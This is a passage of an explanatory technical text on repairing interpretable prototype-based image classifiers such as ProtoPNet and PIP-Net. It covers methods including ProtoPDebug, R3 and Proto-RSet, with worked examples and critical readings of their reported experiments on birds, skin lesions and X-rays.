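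### Faults in the concepts and faults in the weights

ProtoPNet learns its concepts from image labels, so nobody has to list them first. But a learned concept may be bad, and it may change during training. *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes what can go wrong in such a model and how a person might repair it, but reports no experiments.

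They consider any model that first computes concept activations and then combines them with weights, and they set separate requirements for the two steps. The faults in the last column illustrate what it would mean for a bird classifier to fail each one:

| Part of the model | Requirement | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Together they are enough to determine the label | The only prototype for a species shows foliage |
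| Concepts | They are roughly independent of each other | Two prototypes match the same wing |
| Concepts | Each one means something to a person | Nobody can name what the patches show |
| Concepts | Each one is easy to interpret | A prototype matches both throats and heads |
| Weights | They rank the concepts by relevance | A common tail counts for more than a distinctive head |
| Weights | Irrelevant concepts get a weight near zero | A blue square adds to the score |

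The person starts with one prediction and checks whether its explanation contains enough good concepts to reach the correct label. If it does, only the weights need correcting. If it doesn't, the person has to improve the concepts, for example by labelling the images that contain a concept or by marking where it should activate, as the radiologist did for IAIA-BL. These repairs require a concept whose meaning is already fairly clear. When a prototype matches patches that nobody can make sense of, the person can only stop the model from using it.

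Earlier methods each corrected only one kind of fault. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that Stammer and colleagues correct how a model uses its concepts but not the concepts themselves, while IAIA-BL corrects the concepts but does not change the weights.

Penalising a prototype's weight is the obvious way to ban the concept it has learned, but the ban can fail because the penalty is tied to the prototype's position in a list. If prototype 1 changes during further training, the penalty applies to whatever it now represents. Another prototype can also learn the confounder that the correction removed. Relearning a confounder through another part of the network is called *relapse*.

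In their example, half the images of a class contain a green circle and the other half contain a pink triangle. In the training data, all of them also contain a yellow square. A ProtoPNet with two prototypes for the class could use one for the circle and one for the triangle, but a single prototype for the square is enough to identify every training image. If a user bans prototype 1 for matching the square, the model can learn the square again as prototype 2.

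Bontempelli and colleagues propose to remember the rejected concept itself. Their loss penalises any current concept that resembles it:

$$\sum_{c\in M}\sum_j w_j^2\,\kappa(c,c_j)$$

*M* is the memory of rejected concepts, *w*ⱼ is the weight of the current concept *c*ⱼ, and κ measures the similarity of two concepts from 0 to 1. Suppose prototype 1 has moved to the circle, with a similarity of 0.1 to the remembered square, and prototype 2 has moved to the square, with a similarity of 0.9. If both have a weight of 1, the loss is 1.0, and prototype 2 accounts for 0.9 of it. A penalty on prototype 1 alone would have applied to the circle instead of the rejected square.

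The proposal depends on a good measure of similarity, which is hard to choose. Measuring how often two concepts activate on the same images would make a wheel and a licence plate count as similar, because both appear on cars. Comparing where in the image they activate is more precise. In a ProtoPNet, comparing the prototype vectors directly takes much less computation, though Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of this comparison isn't entirely clear. If the measure is too loose, the loss will also penalize useful concepts, and if it is too strict, it will miss a slightly altered confounder.

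The same loss can apply to one image, a class or the whole dataset. For example, snow is irrelevant to the class "wolf" but useful for the class "winter", while a model should ignore marks left by an X-ray scanner for every class.

### Rejecting a prototype with a click

*But that's not why* (Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues, 2022) tested feedback on learned concepts with a ProtoPNet that had 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. The task is meant for people who know nothing about machine learning. A person looks at the image patch that represents each prototype and rejects the prototype if the patch doesn't show a bird.

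They compared two ways of acting on a rejection. The simpler one, which they call masking, cuts the rejected prototypes out of the class scores and retrains the final layer to compensate. (This masks a prototype, and has nothing to do with masking pixels.) The other, revision, keeps all 2,000 prototypes but moves the rejected ones elsewhere. It stores a copy of each rejected vector, called an *antitype*, and adds a term to the training objective that pushes prototypes away from it:

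$$\text{Refine}=\max\left[\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}\right]\times\frac{1}{-\log\varepsilon}$$

Here *d* is the squared distance between a prototype and an antitype. This is ProtoPNet's activation formula, scaled to a maximum of 1 and used as a loss. With ε = 0.0001, the loss is 1 when the two vectors are identical, 0.5 at *d* = 0.01 and about 0.08 at *d* = 1. The loss therefore pushes a prototype away strongly only when it is close to an antitype.

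An antitype pushes a prototype away but doesn't guide it towards a bird. ProtoPNet's clustering loss pulls the prototype towards patches from images of its own class, and the nearest patch may show a wing or another piece of background. Gerstenberger and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure. In each round, they project every prototype onto its nearest training patch, collect the person's rejections, add them to the stored antitypes and train again. They found that this works even with the convolutional network's weights fixed, which makes each round faster.

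Before any feedback, an average of 206 prototypes showed only background, and some of them had substantial weights in the final layer. After the first round of revision, between 38 and 77 prototypes showed only background, all on different patches from before, and after five rounds none did. The number of prototypes with at least three quarters of their patch on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583, so revision also improved many that the feedback had never rejected.

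Revision lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 74.9%. Masking lowered it only to 77.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest that revision loses more information because it keeps prototypes out of larger areas of background. Losing that information might be a good thing, since the test photographs contain the same kinds of background as the training photographs, and a classifier can use the background to score well on them. But the researchers didn't test either model on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the classifier more reliable.

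It is also unclear how well untrained people would do, because the user in these experiments was a program. It had the outline of each bird and rejected a prototype only if the patch didn't touch the bird at all. A person would probably also reject a patch of sky with a sliver of wingtip in it. Gerstenberger and colleagues put the effort at about 350 clicks, far less than masking 6,200 training images by hand. But that figure appears to count only rejections, and someone who checked all 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds would look at 10,000 patches. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest showing only some of the prototypes in each round.

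Antitypes offer some protection against relapse, because they stay in place after the rejected prototype has moved away and can repel others that come near. But an antitype is only a position among the patch embeddings, and it represents a patch of sky only as long as the convolutional network gives that patch the same embedding. If the network trains further, the sky's embedding can move, and the antitype will then repel prototypes from a position that no longer represents sky. Keeping the network fixed avoids this but also stops it from learning better features for the birds. Bontempelli and colleagues later stored cut-outs of the rejected image patches instead and trained the model to forget them.

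Prototypes that mix good and bad features remained a problem for all these methods. Masking such a prototype also removes the good feature, and an antitype pushes the prototype away without separating the two features. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had met the same problem with text, where one feature may detect several patterns, some useful and some harmful. They suggested combining their method with text representations that keep different patterns separate, which would mean building a different model instead of repairing the existing one.

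## Retraining a prototype network to forget marked concepts

In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli and colleagues turned their idea of remembering rejected concepts into a working method called ProtoPDebug. A person marks image patches in which a ProtoPNet's prototypes match a confounder. The software stores the patches, and further training penalises any prototype that matches them. This is more work than deleting the bad prototypes, but deletion alone can easily fail.

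### Why deleting a prototype may not help

After deleting a prototype, a developer can *fine-tune* the others (train them further from their current values). But the training images still contain the confounder, and matching it still lowers the classification error, so the model can easily learn to match it again.

The developer can avoid this by freezing the remaining prototypes and refitting only the final layer. The new weights can then use only what those prototypes already match. A network can reach high training accuracy through a strong confounder alone, so training does little to make it learn anything else well.

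Bontempelli and colleagues found examples of this in ProtoPNets they trained on bird photographs with coloured squares. Each species had two prototypes. In one network, both prototypes of a species matched the square, so deleting them would have left nothing to recognise the bird by. ProtoPNet's training objective has no term that makes a class's prototypes differ. When Bontempelli and colleagues added such a term, one prototype still matched the square, and the other matched something neither interpretable nor useful for recognising the species.

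These examples of individual prototypes show that the problem can occur, but not how often. Having only two prototypes per species makes the problem worse. A network with ten per species, or a PIP-Net with hundreds of shared ones, would probably have more good prototypes left after a deletion.

### One round of feedback

In each round of ProtoPDebug, the software first finds the training images that activate each prototype most strongly and highlights the area that the prototype matches. Bontempelli and colleagues used five images per prototype for birds and ten for X-rays.

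The person judges each highlighted area separately. In the code that Bontempelli and colleagues published, the person types "y" if the area covers only background and the model should forget it, "r" if it covers part of the bird and the model should remember it, and "n" to go to the next area without storing anything.

The software then makes a cut-out of each area to forget or remember. The cut-out is a box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation on that image, or several boxes if the activation is in separate places. For their study with laypeople, Bontempelli and colleagues kept only the 5% of pixels with the highest activation. The difference matters when a prototype responds weakly to much of the image, because a box around 95% of the activation could include part of the bird as well as the background.

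Cut-outs of confounders go into a set of forbidden concepts, and cut-outs of good features go into a set of valid concepts. Both sets have a separate list for each class, so the person can forbid a patch for one class or for every class.

Next, the software fine-tunes the model from the previous round with penalties based on the two sets. This changes the prototypes, so the person has to look at them again in the next round. The procedure ends when the person finds no more confounders.

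The forbidden concepts are pieces of images, so the software can compute new embeddings for them when the convolutional network changes. This isn't possible with the antitypes of Gerstenberger and colleagues. The experiments hardly test this advantage because Bontempelli and colleagues froze the embedding layer so that training would mainly change the prototypes.

They also switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with the nearest training patch. Projection pulled prototypes closer to strong confounders, and they didn't want to make the uncorrected ProtoPNet look worse than necessary. Without projection, a prototype is no longer an exact copy of a training patch, so the person judges the patches closest to it, which may not show everything it responds to.

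### The two losses

The *forgetting loss* penalises prototypes for matching forbidden patches, and the *remembering loss* rewards them for matching valid ones:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}=-\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\;\min_{p\in P_y,\;u\in V_y}\mathrm{act}(p,u)$$

Here *v* is the number of classes. For class *y*, *P* is its set of prototypes, *F* its forbidden patches and *V* its valid patches. The function act is ProtoPNet's activation formula, applied to the embedding of a stored patch. Fine-tuning minimises

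$$\ell+\lambda_f\,\ell_{\mathrm{for}}+\lambda_r\,\ell_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

where ℓ is the usual ProtoPNet objective and the two λ values set the strength of the new terms.

Suppose a model has five bird species, and only the crested auklet has a forbidden patch, a blue square. The auklet has two prototypes. To begin with, prototype 1 is very close to the square, at a squared distance of 0.01, and prototype 2 is far from it, at a squared distance of 4. The activation formula gives 4.62 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The forgetting loss takes the larger number and divides it by the five classes. With λ_f at 100, the value in the bird experiments, the penalty develops as follows:

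| Situation | Activation of prototype 1 on the square | Activation of prototype 2 on the square | Forgetting loss | Added to the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 matches the square | 4.62 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 92 |
| Prototype 1 has moved away | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| Prototype 2 has moved to the square | 0.22 | 4.62 | 0.92 | 92 |

By comparison, guessing evenly among five species gives a classification error of only 1.6, so a prototype that matches the square adds far more to the loss than it can take off the classification error. In the last row, the network has relapsed, and prototype 2 now matches the square. The loss takes the maximum over all the auklet's prototypes, so it penalises prototype 2 as heavily as it penalised prototype 1.

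The remembering loss depends on the weakest match between any prototype of a class and any of its valid patches. If someone marks a head and a wing as valid, and one prototype matches heads while the other matches wings, the weakest match is between a prototype and the part it isn't supposed to show. As written, the loss then pulls each prototype towards both parts. Bontempelli and colleagues set the loss's weight to zero for birds, where they didn't need it, and to 0.01 towards the end for X-rays.

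### Coloured squares in bird photographs

For their first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues wanted a confounder they fully controlled. They took five bird species and added a coloured square at a random position in every training photograph of three of them, using a different colour for each species. The test photographs had no squares. They called this dataset CUB5box.

The experiment compared ProtoPDebug with IAIA-BL, the method that penalises prototypes for activating outside a mask. ProtoPDebug received three examples, one of each square. IAIA-BL received either three masks or masks on 5%, 20% or 100% of the training images. The experiment also included two ordinary ProtoPNets, one trained on the photographs with squares and the other on the same photographs without them. ProtoPDebug and IAIA-BL had their feedback from the start, so nobody had to inspect prototypes between rounds.

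All the models classified the training images almost perfectly, but their F1 scores on the test images differed widely. With three masks, IAIA-BL did no better than the uncorrected ProtoPNet. It improved with more masks, but even with a mask on every image it didn't reach the level of the network trained without squares. ProtoPDebug reached that level with its three examples.

This test favours ProtoPDebug, because a square of one colour looks much the same everywhere and a single patch describes it almost completely, which no single patch could do for foliage. Bontempelli and colleagues tried four strengths for IAIA-BL's penalty and chose the one with the best test score. That choice favours IAIA-BL, but they say that changing the strength gave inconsistent results, so a better-tuned version might have closed more of the gap.

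ProtoPDebug also occasionally learned a prototype for water, which nobody had forbidden. In the next experiment, people were therefore asked to look for new confounders after each correction.

### Asking laypeople about real backgrounds

To find species with strong natural confounders, Bontempelli and colleagues made test images by pasting birds onto the backgrounds of other species. They trained one ProtoPNet on complete photographs and another on birds with the background removed. They kept the 20 species for which removing the background made the largest difference on the pasted images, repeated the comparison among those 20, and chose the worst five for correction. The resulting dataset is called CUB5nat.

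The raters were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. In each round, ten new raters decided whether each highlighted patch covered part of a bird or only background. If at least 80% of them chose background, the patch counted as a confounder. A prototype passed once its best-matching image contained no confounder.

People took about six seconds per image and agreed with each other 96% of the time. The question was easy, but a bonus for matching other participants' answers may have raised agreement a little. The first group saw 97 patches and flagged 19 as background. The second saw 74 and flagged six, and the third saw 78 and flagged three, none of which stopped a prototype from passing.

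At first, the model had prototypes for branches in two of the species and for sky in a third. The first correction removed most of these confounders, but the model then had a prototype for the sea behind the black-footed albatross. Banning one piece of background doesn't prevent the model from learning another that also appears with the species. A second correction fixed this, and all the prototypes then passed.

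Bontempelli and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, and they used *activation precision* to measure how well each prototype focused on the bird. Activation precision looks at the 5% of pixels where a prototype's activation is highest and gives the share of that activation that falls on the bird. Each species has two prototypes and therefore two values:

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
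|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The paper's summary gives a mean activation precision of 0.68 before correction, but this averages only the first prototype of each species. The average over all ten prototypes is 0.72, so the improvement is slightly smaller than reported, though still large.

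Most of the gain in F1 comes from the flycatcher and the violetear. The sparrow's prototypes moved onto the bird about as successfully as the flycatcher's, but its F1 rose by only 0.01. Moving a prototype off the background stops the model from relying on the background, but the model still needs a feature that identifies the species. The two values for each species are nearly identical after correction, which suggests that both prototypes may have ended up on the same part of the bird.

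The experiment followed a single sequence of corrections on five species. Bontempelli and colleagues chose those species because an uncorrected model had done badly on the pasted images. This choice probably exaggerates the gain, since some of the bad results may have been chance. But the test measures the right thing, because a model that relies on the original backgrounds loses its advantage on these images.

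### Chest X-rays

The third experiment returned to COVID-19, using data from the same sources as DeGrave and colleagues. Bontempelli and colleagues simplified the task to distinguishing radiographs with COVID-19 from those with no disease. They trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative radiographs and tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative ones from other collections.

The researchers gave the feedback themselves. They had no specialist to say which parts of the lung were relevant, so they forbade only obvious confounders, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 during the corrections.

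When Bontempelli and colleagues repeated the last two rounds without the remembering loss, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. They suggest that remembering is especially important when confounders are everywhere, because the network may struggle to find anything else. They also stored valid patches from images where a prototype had no activation, to pull the prototype towards them.

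The improvement is large, but the corrected model's F1 of 0.54 is still poor. If F1 is the average over the two classes, calling every test image positive would score about 0.26, the same as the uncorrected model, and tossing a coin would score about 0.49. If F1 refers only to the COVID-19 class, calling every image positive would score 0.51. On either reading, the corrected model is only slightly better than one that ignores the image. The correction stopped the model from labelling far too many people as positive, but didn't make it a useful detector of COVID-19.

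### Later tests of the forgetting loss

None of these experiments measures how much worse ProtoPDebug's simpler alternative would have done. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) includes that comparison, using PIP-Nets instead of ProtoPNets. Six people looked at the ten patches that most activated each prototype and marked the prototypes that seemed spurious. The researchers then corrected the models in several ways, using each person's feedback separately.

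They tested the models on Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background usually gives the answer away, and on MetaShift, another collection of photographs with known confounders. A good average can hide failures on unusual images, such as a waterbird on land. They therefore also measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and confounder the model handles worst:

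| Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Remove the marked prototypes | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Remove them, then retrain normally | 72.5% | 53.3% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Removing prototypes helped a little, but ordinary retraining afterwards erased most of the gain. The relapse argument predicts this, and Enouen and Galhotra interpret it the same way. However, the differences are small, and the results varied by one to four points from session to session.

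ProtoPDebug did no better than leaving the model alone. One reason could be the change of model. ProtoPDebug's loss relies on the distance between a patch and a prototype assigned to a class, while PIP-Net has no such distances and its classes share prototypes. Enouen and Galhotra had to adapt the loss to penalise the network for activating on the stored patches, and they may not have found the best settings for a competing method. They also retrained the whole network, which gives it more ways to relearn a confounder than if only the prototypes can change.

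Their own method, CBDebug, addresses the reason confounders come back. It uses the activations of the marked prototypes to estimate how strongly each training image contains the confounder. It then gives more weight in training to images that go against the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on grass. It also pastes patches of the marked concepts into images that follow the pattern, such as bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. The confounder then predicts the label less well, so relearning it improves the model less. ProtoPDebug's penalty leaves the images unchanged, and any confounder that isn't on the forbidden list remains as useful as before.

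In another comparison, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) corrected a model with ProtoPDebug, using the answers of one participant who had found every confounded prototype on the researchers' reference list. ProtoPDebug penalizes forbidden matches but can't rule them out, and 21 prototypes, or 6.3% of the total, still matched confounders afterwards. The paper's own method, which can guarantee that a rejected prototype stays out of the model, left seven confounded prototypes that the participant hadn't marked.

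### Predicting people's ratings

ProtoPDebug needs people in every round because each correction produces new prototypes that nobody has seen. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*. Their method is called R3, after the three steps in the title. They collected ratings once and trained a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model can then rate any number of new prototypes. This approach comes from work on language models and other systems that learn from human preferences.

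The raters scored bird photographs from 1 to 5, each shown with a heatmap of one prototype's activation. Their written instructions were to base the initial score on how much of the highlighted area lay on the bird. They could then add or subtract a point depending on how characteristic the highlighted body part was. Li and colleagues used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to collect six scores for each of 700 photograph-prototype pairs, then averaged the scores for each pair. They used 500 pairs for training and 200 for testing.

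Instead of training the reward model to reproduce the scores, they turned the scores into comparisons. Any two rated combinations give a comparison, so 500 ratings were enough for about 49,000 of them, even after leaving out combinations with scores less than half a point apart. If the reward model gives combination *a* a reward *r* with subscript *a*, and likewise for *b*, the probability that people prefer *a* is

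$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}}$$

For example, rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 give a probability of about 60% that people prefer the first. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' preferences as probable as possible. On comparisons from the 200 test combinations, it gave the higher reward to the one with the higher human score 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

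R3 then uses the reward model to improve the prototypes. The *reweighing* step moves a prototype gradually towards patches with a high reward. For a prototype *p*, it maximises

$$\sum_{i}\frac{r(x_i,p)}{100\,\|z_i-p\|^2+1}$$

The sum runs over the training images of the prototype's class, *z*ᵢ is the patch of image *i* closest to the prototype, and *r* is the reward for that image and prototype. At a squared distance of 0.01, a patch with a reward of 0.8 adds 0.4 to the sum, while one with a reward of 0.2 adds 0.1, so moving the prototype closer to the first patch increases the sum much more. Li and colleagues apply this step only to prototypes with a low average reward, so that good ones stay where they are.

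Reweighing can't fix a prototype that matches only background, because all the patches near it are background too. The *reselection* step replaces such prototypes. It picks a random patch from a random image of the same class and uses the reward model to rate it as a prototype across the class's images. If the average reward is high enough and no other prototype already uses the patch, it becomes the new prototype. Otherwise the step tries another patch. Searching every patch for the one with the highest reward took longer and made the prototypes more alike. In one network with 2,000 prototypes, Li and colleagues replaced 384 through reselection and adjusted 644 through reweighing.

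Both steps change the prototypes without changing the rest of the network, which no longer fits them. The final step, *retraining*, runs ProtoPNet's ordinary training again from the improved prototypes. The results for 200 bird species were:

| Base network | Accuracy before | After changing the prototypes | After retraining | Activation precision before | Activation precision after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
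| VGG-19, five prototypes per species | 76.3% | 62.8% | 77.8% | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| VGG-19 | 77.6% | 50.4% | 79.6% | 63.1% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7% | 58.1% | 80.2% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 56.4% | 80.3% | 71.5% | 83.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 54.7% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 89.4% |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8% | 62.8% | 79.5% | 82.6% | 87.6% |

The networks without a note had ten prototypes per species. Accuracy fell by 14 to 27 points when the prototypes changed, and retraining brought it back to slightly above the original level in all but one network. The average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Activation precision is better evidence than the reward, because R3 selects prototypes by their reward and should therefore raise it whether or not the reward model is right.

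Retraining had no penalty for relapse, yet the prototypes mostly stayed on the birds, with an average activation precision of 86.1% before retraining and 86.8% after. This seems to conflict with Bontempelli and colleagues' warning, but the two situations differ. Natural backgrounds across 200 species probably predict the label less well than a coloured square that appears in every photograph of one species. R3 also starts retraining with a full set of prototypes that already match parts of birds. The relapse argument is strongest when the confounder easily predicts the label and the remaining prototypes are poor.

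Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict in the long run, because shortcuts have only limited predictive power and a model does better without them. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs. The corrected networks were also trained for longer, which alone might account for a gain of one or two points, and the comparison doesn't include an uncorrected ProtoPNet with the same extra training.

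The reward model's quality depends on how many ratings it learns from, and a poor one lowers the networks' accuracy. Li and colleagues repeated the correction with fewer ratings, combining the predictions of all six networks each time. The combined accuracy was 82.9% before correction, 77.7% with 100 ratings and 80.2% with 200. It took 300 ratings to match the original networks and 500 to reach 84.4%.

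R3 worked about as well on photographs of 196 types of car, where it raised the combined accuracy from 90.4% to 91.6%. This required new ratings and a new reward model, because the one trained on birds doesn't apply to cars. R3 also raised accuracy by about one percentage point in each of two later prototype networks that were already more accurate than ProtoPNet.

A reward model passes on the raters' mistakes to every prototype it scores. People may give low scores to features that look meaningless but help identify a bird, such as texture or contrast, and R3 would then move prototypes away from them. R3 also left some duplicate prototypes, because several prototypes of a class can earn a high reward for the same part of the bird. Because people rated one photograph at a time, a prototype that matches the head in one photograph and the wing in another could get a high score for both.

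## Removing a prototype by changing only the final layer

ProtoPDebug and R3 retrain the network after a correction, which takes time and can produce new faulty prototypes. A faster repair changes only the final layer. A prototype affects a class score only through its weight for that class, so setting all its weights to zero removes it from the model's decisions. The rest of the model stays the same, and nobody has to draw masks or choose a penalty strength.

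### Switching off prototypes in PIP-Net

Gerstenberger and colleagues had already removed rejected prototypes from a ProtoPNet, but they didn't test whether the model had stopped relying on the background. Nauta and colleagues ran such a test with PIP-Net, the network whose classes share prototypes. They used skin photographs in which coloured calibration patches appear in about half the images of benign lesions and in none of the images of malignant lesions.

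To find the prototypes responsible, they used existing outlines of the patches. They counted a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where the model detected it overlapped a patch. This gave 43 prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues set the weights of all of them to zero. A program made the selection, but they point out that a person could have made it by eye, since the model used only 119 prototypes in all. They also pasted coloured patches into the malignant test images to see whether a patch alone could change the diagnosis. The model classified the following shares of images correctly:

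| Test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, as photographed | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with a pasted patch | 9.1% | 65.7% |
| Benign, with a patch | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without a patch | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Full test set, nothing pasted | 94.1% | 93.5% |

Before the correction, pasting a patch into the image made the model classify nearly every malignant lesion as benign. Afterwards, the patch made little difference. The problem was not visible on the ordinary test set, where the repaired model looks slightly worse than the faulty one.

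The correction also changed some results on images without patches. PIP-Net's weights can't be negative, so removing evidence for "benign" can only lower the benign score. The model therefore classifies more malignant images correctly and more benign ones incorrectly, as in the table. Since these images have no patches, some of the 43 prototypes must also have matched other things, perhaps ordinary skin. The 20% threshold allows this, because up to four fifths of a prototype's matches could lie outside the patches.

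The results for benign images with patches are harder to interpret. After the correction, the model found an average of 2.6 relevant prototypes in them, down from 13.6, but still classified almost all of them correctly. Nauta and colleagues conclude that it had also learned good evidence for benign lesions. But even after the correction, it did better on these images than on benign images without patches. The lesions in them may be easier to recognise, or the remaining prototypes may match something else that occurs with the patches.

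The same repair was less successful on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital. Of the 42 prototypes that counted as evidence for a fracture, 20 activated only on one view. Staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and patients who can't move often have a broken hip. After Nauta and colleagues switched off these prototypes, about half of the X-rays with this view got a score of zero for both classes. PIP-Net's users are meant to read this as no decision, which is safer than a decision based on the camera angle but leaves the model with no answer for many of the patients who most need one.

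Some of the 20 prototypes may have been worth keeping. On ankle X-rays, Nauta and colleagues found one prototype that matched a joint only in front views and another that matched the same area only in side views, and they considered this reasonable. A hip fracture also looks different from different angles, so a prototype that activates on a single view might match the fracture itself. Nauta and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the corrected hip model, so it is hard to tell how much good evidence they removed along with the shortcut. They suggest refitting the final layer after a removal, possibly with a few images that lack the confounder, but leave this to future work.

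Switching off prototypes also requires a PIP-Net that works. *MedicalPatchNet* trained one on chest X-rays with 14 labels, but it made meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" and "support devices". The paper was comparing PIP-Net with its own model, so better settings might have helped. There is also little evidence from clinics. Jeroen Geerdink, one of Nauta's co-authors, later worked on an interface for doctors to give PIP-Net feedback on hip fractures. The project's abstract, *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced ...* (2025), describes PIP-Net's practical effectiveness in medical work as unexplored.

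### Choosing among many good final layers

Setting one weight to zero leaves the other weights unchanged, even though they were trained to work with it. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, by Jon Donnelly and colleagues, introduces a method called Proto-RSet that adjusts the others too, usually within seconds. It computes in advance a large *Rashomon set*, meaning a set of final layers that are all nearly as good as the best one. When a user rejects a prototype, the software picks from this set a final layer that doesn't use it.

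The method starts from a trained ProtoPNet and freezes the network and the prototypes. Each training image then has a fixed list of activations, and the only open question is how to weight them. Fitting these weights is multiclass logistic regression, a standard problem whose loss surface is shaped like a bowl, so ordinary training can find the best weights *w*\*. Near the bottom of the bowl, a quadratic formula approximates the loss:

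$$\ell(w)\approx \ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{T}H\,(w-w^*)$$

*H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. The formula has no first-order term because the surface is flat at its lowest point. The developer then sets the highest acceptable loss θ. Donnelly and colleagues set it 10% above the minimum in most of their experiments. All the weights that satisfy

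$$\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{T}H\,(w-w^*)\le \theta-\ell(w^*)$$

form an ellipsoid centred on *w*\*.

A model doesn't use prototype *j* if the weight *w*ⱼ is zero. The points where *w*ⱼ is zero form a plane (a hyperplane, when there are more than three weights). If the plane cuts through the ellipsoid, every point on the cut is an acceptable model without the prototype. The cut is an ellipsoid with one fewer dimension, so the user can remove the next prototype in the same way. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, the software reports that the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the limit.

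An example with two prototypes shows why the other weights matter. Suppose the best weights are 1 and 1, the rows of the Hessian are (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the developer accepts an increase in loss of up to 0.8. If the first weight changes by *a* and the second by *b*, the formula gives an increase of *a*² + *ab* + *b*²:

| First weight | Second weight | Increase in loss | Within the limit of 0.8? |
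|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | No |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | Yes |

Setting only the first weight to zero raises the loss above the limit. Also raising the second weight to 1.5 reduces the loss to 0.75, the lowest possible without the first prototype. This is within the limit, so the removal succeeds. If the limit were 0.7, the software would not remove the prototype.

The adjustments can be large in real models. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype of the least auklet, the weight of another prototype of the same species rose from 5.0 to 9.0.

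This compensation can also preserve a confounder. Suppose both prototypes in the example match the same blue square. They activate on the same images, so either can replace the other, and the Hessian's rows might be (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2). Removing the first prototype now raises the loss by only about 0.1 if the second weight rises to 1.95. The new model depends on the square almost as much as the old one, which is a relapse even though no prototype has changed. To prevent it, the user has to find and mark every prototype that matches the square. ProtoPDebug, by contrast, uses one stored patch to penalise all the prototypes of a class that match it.

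Users can also require a prototype to have at least a certain weight, for example because it shows something medically important. The models that meet this requirement form an ellipsoid with a piece cut off, which is harder to compute with, so the software applies such requirements after all removals.

The full Hessian would be too large for most computers' memory. A ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes has 400,000 final-layer weights, and their Hessian has 160 billion entries. Donnelly and colleagues therefore keep only the weight between each prototype and its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and four million entries, a 40,000-fold reduction. They report that this cuts the memory needed from 5.12 terabytes to 128 megabytes. With 32-bit numbers, the correct figures are 640 gigabytes and 16 megabytes, so they seem to have labelled bits as bytes.

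The paper's abstract guarantees that the model will stay accurate after the user's changes, but only on the training set. If the training images contain a confounder, a model that relies on it has a low loss on them. The limit θ then favours models that still use the confounder in some way, and it may rule out a model that ignores the confounder and would do better on other images. The guarantee also depends on the quadratic formula, which becomes less reliable as the weights move further from *w*\*. A developer can check the formula by computing the true loss of the final model.

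### Removing prototypes at random

Donnelly and colleagues first tested how many prototypes they could remove before accuracy fell. They used photographs of birds, cars and dogs, with six base networks for each. Once a ProtoPNet was trained, computing the set of final layers took less than 20 minutes in all 18 cases. They then removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each model, one after another, and Proto-RSet kept test accuracy at or slightly above its original level.

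They compared it with ProtoPDebug and three simpler methods. One only sets the weights of the removed prototypes to zero. Another also retrains the final layer with a penalty on those weights. The third, which they call hard removal, permanently removes the prototypes and refits all the other weights.

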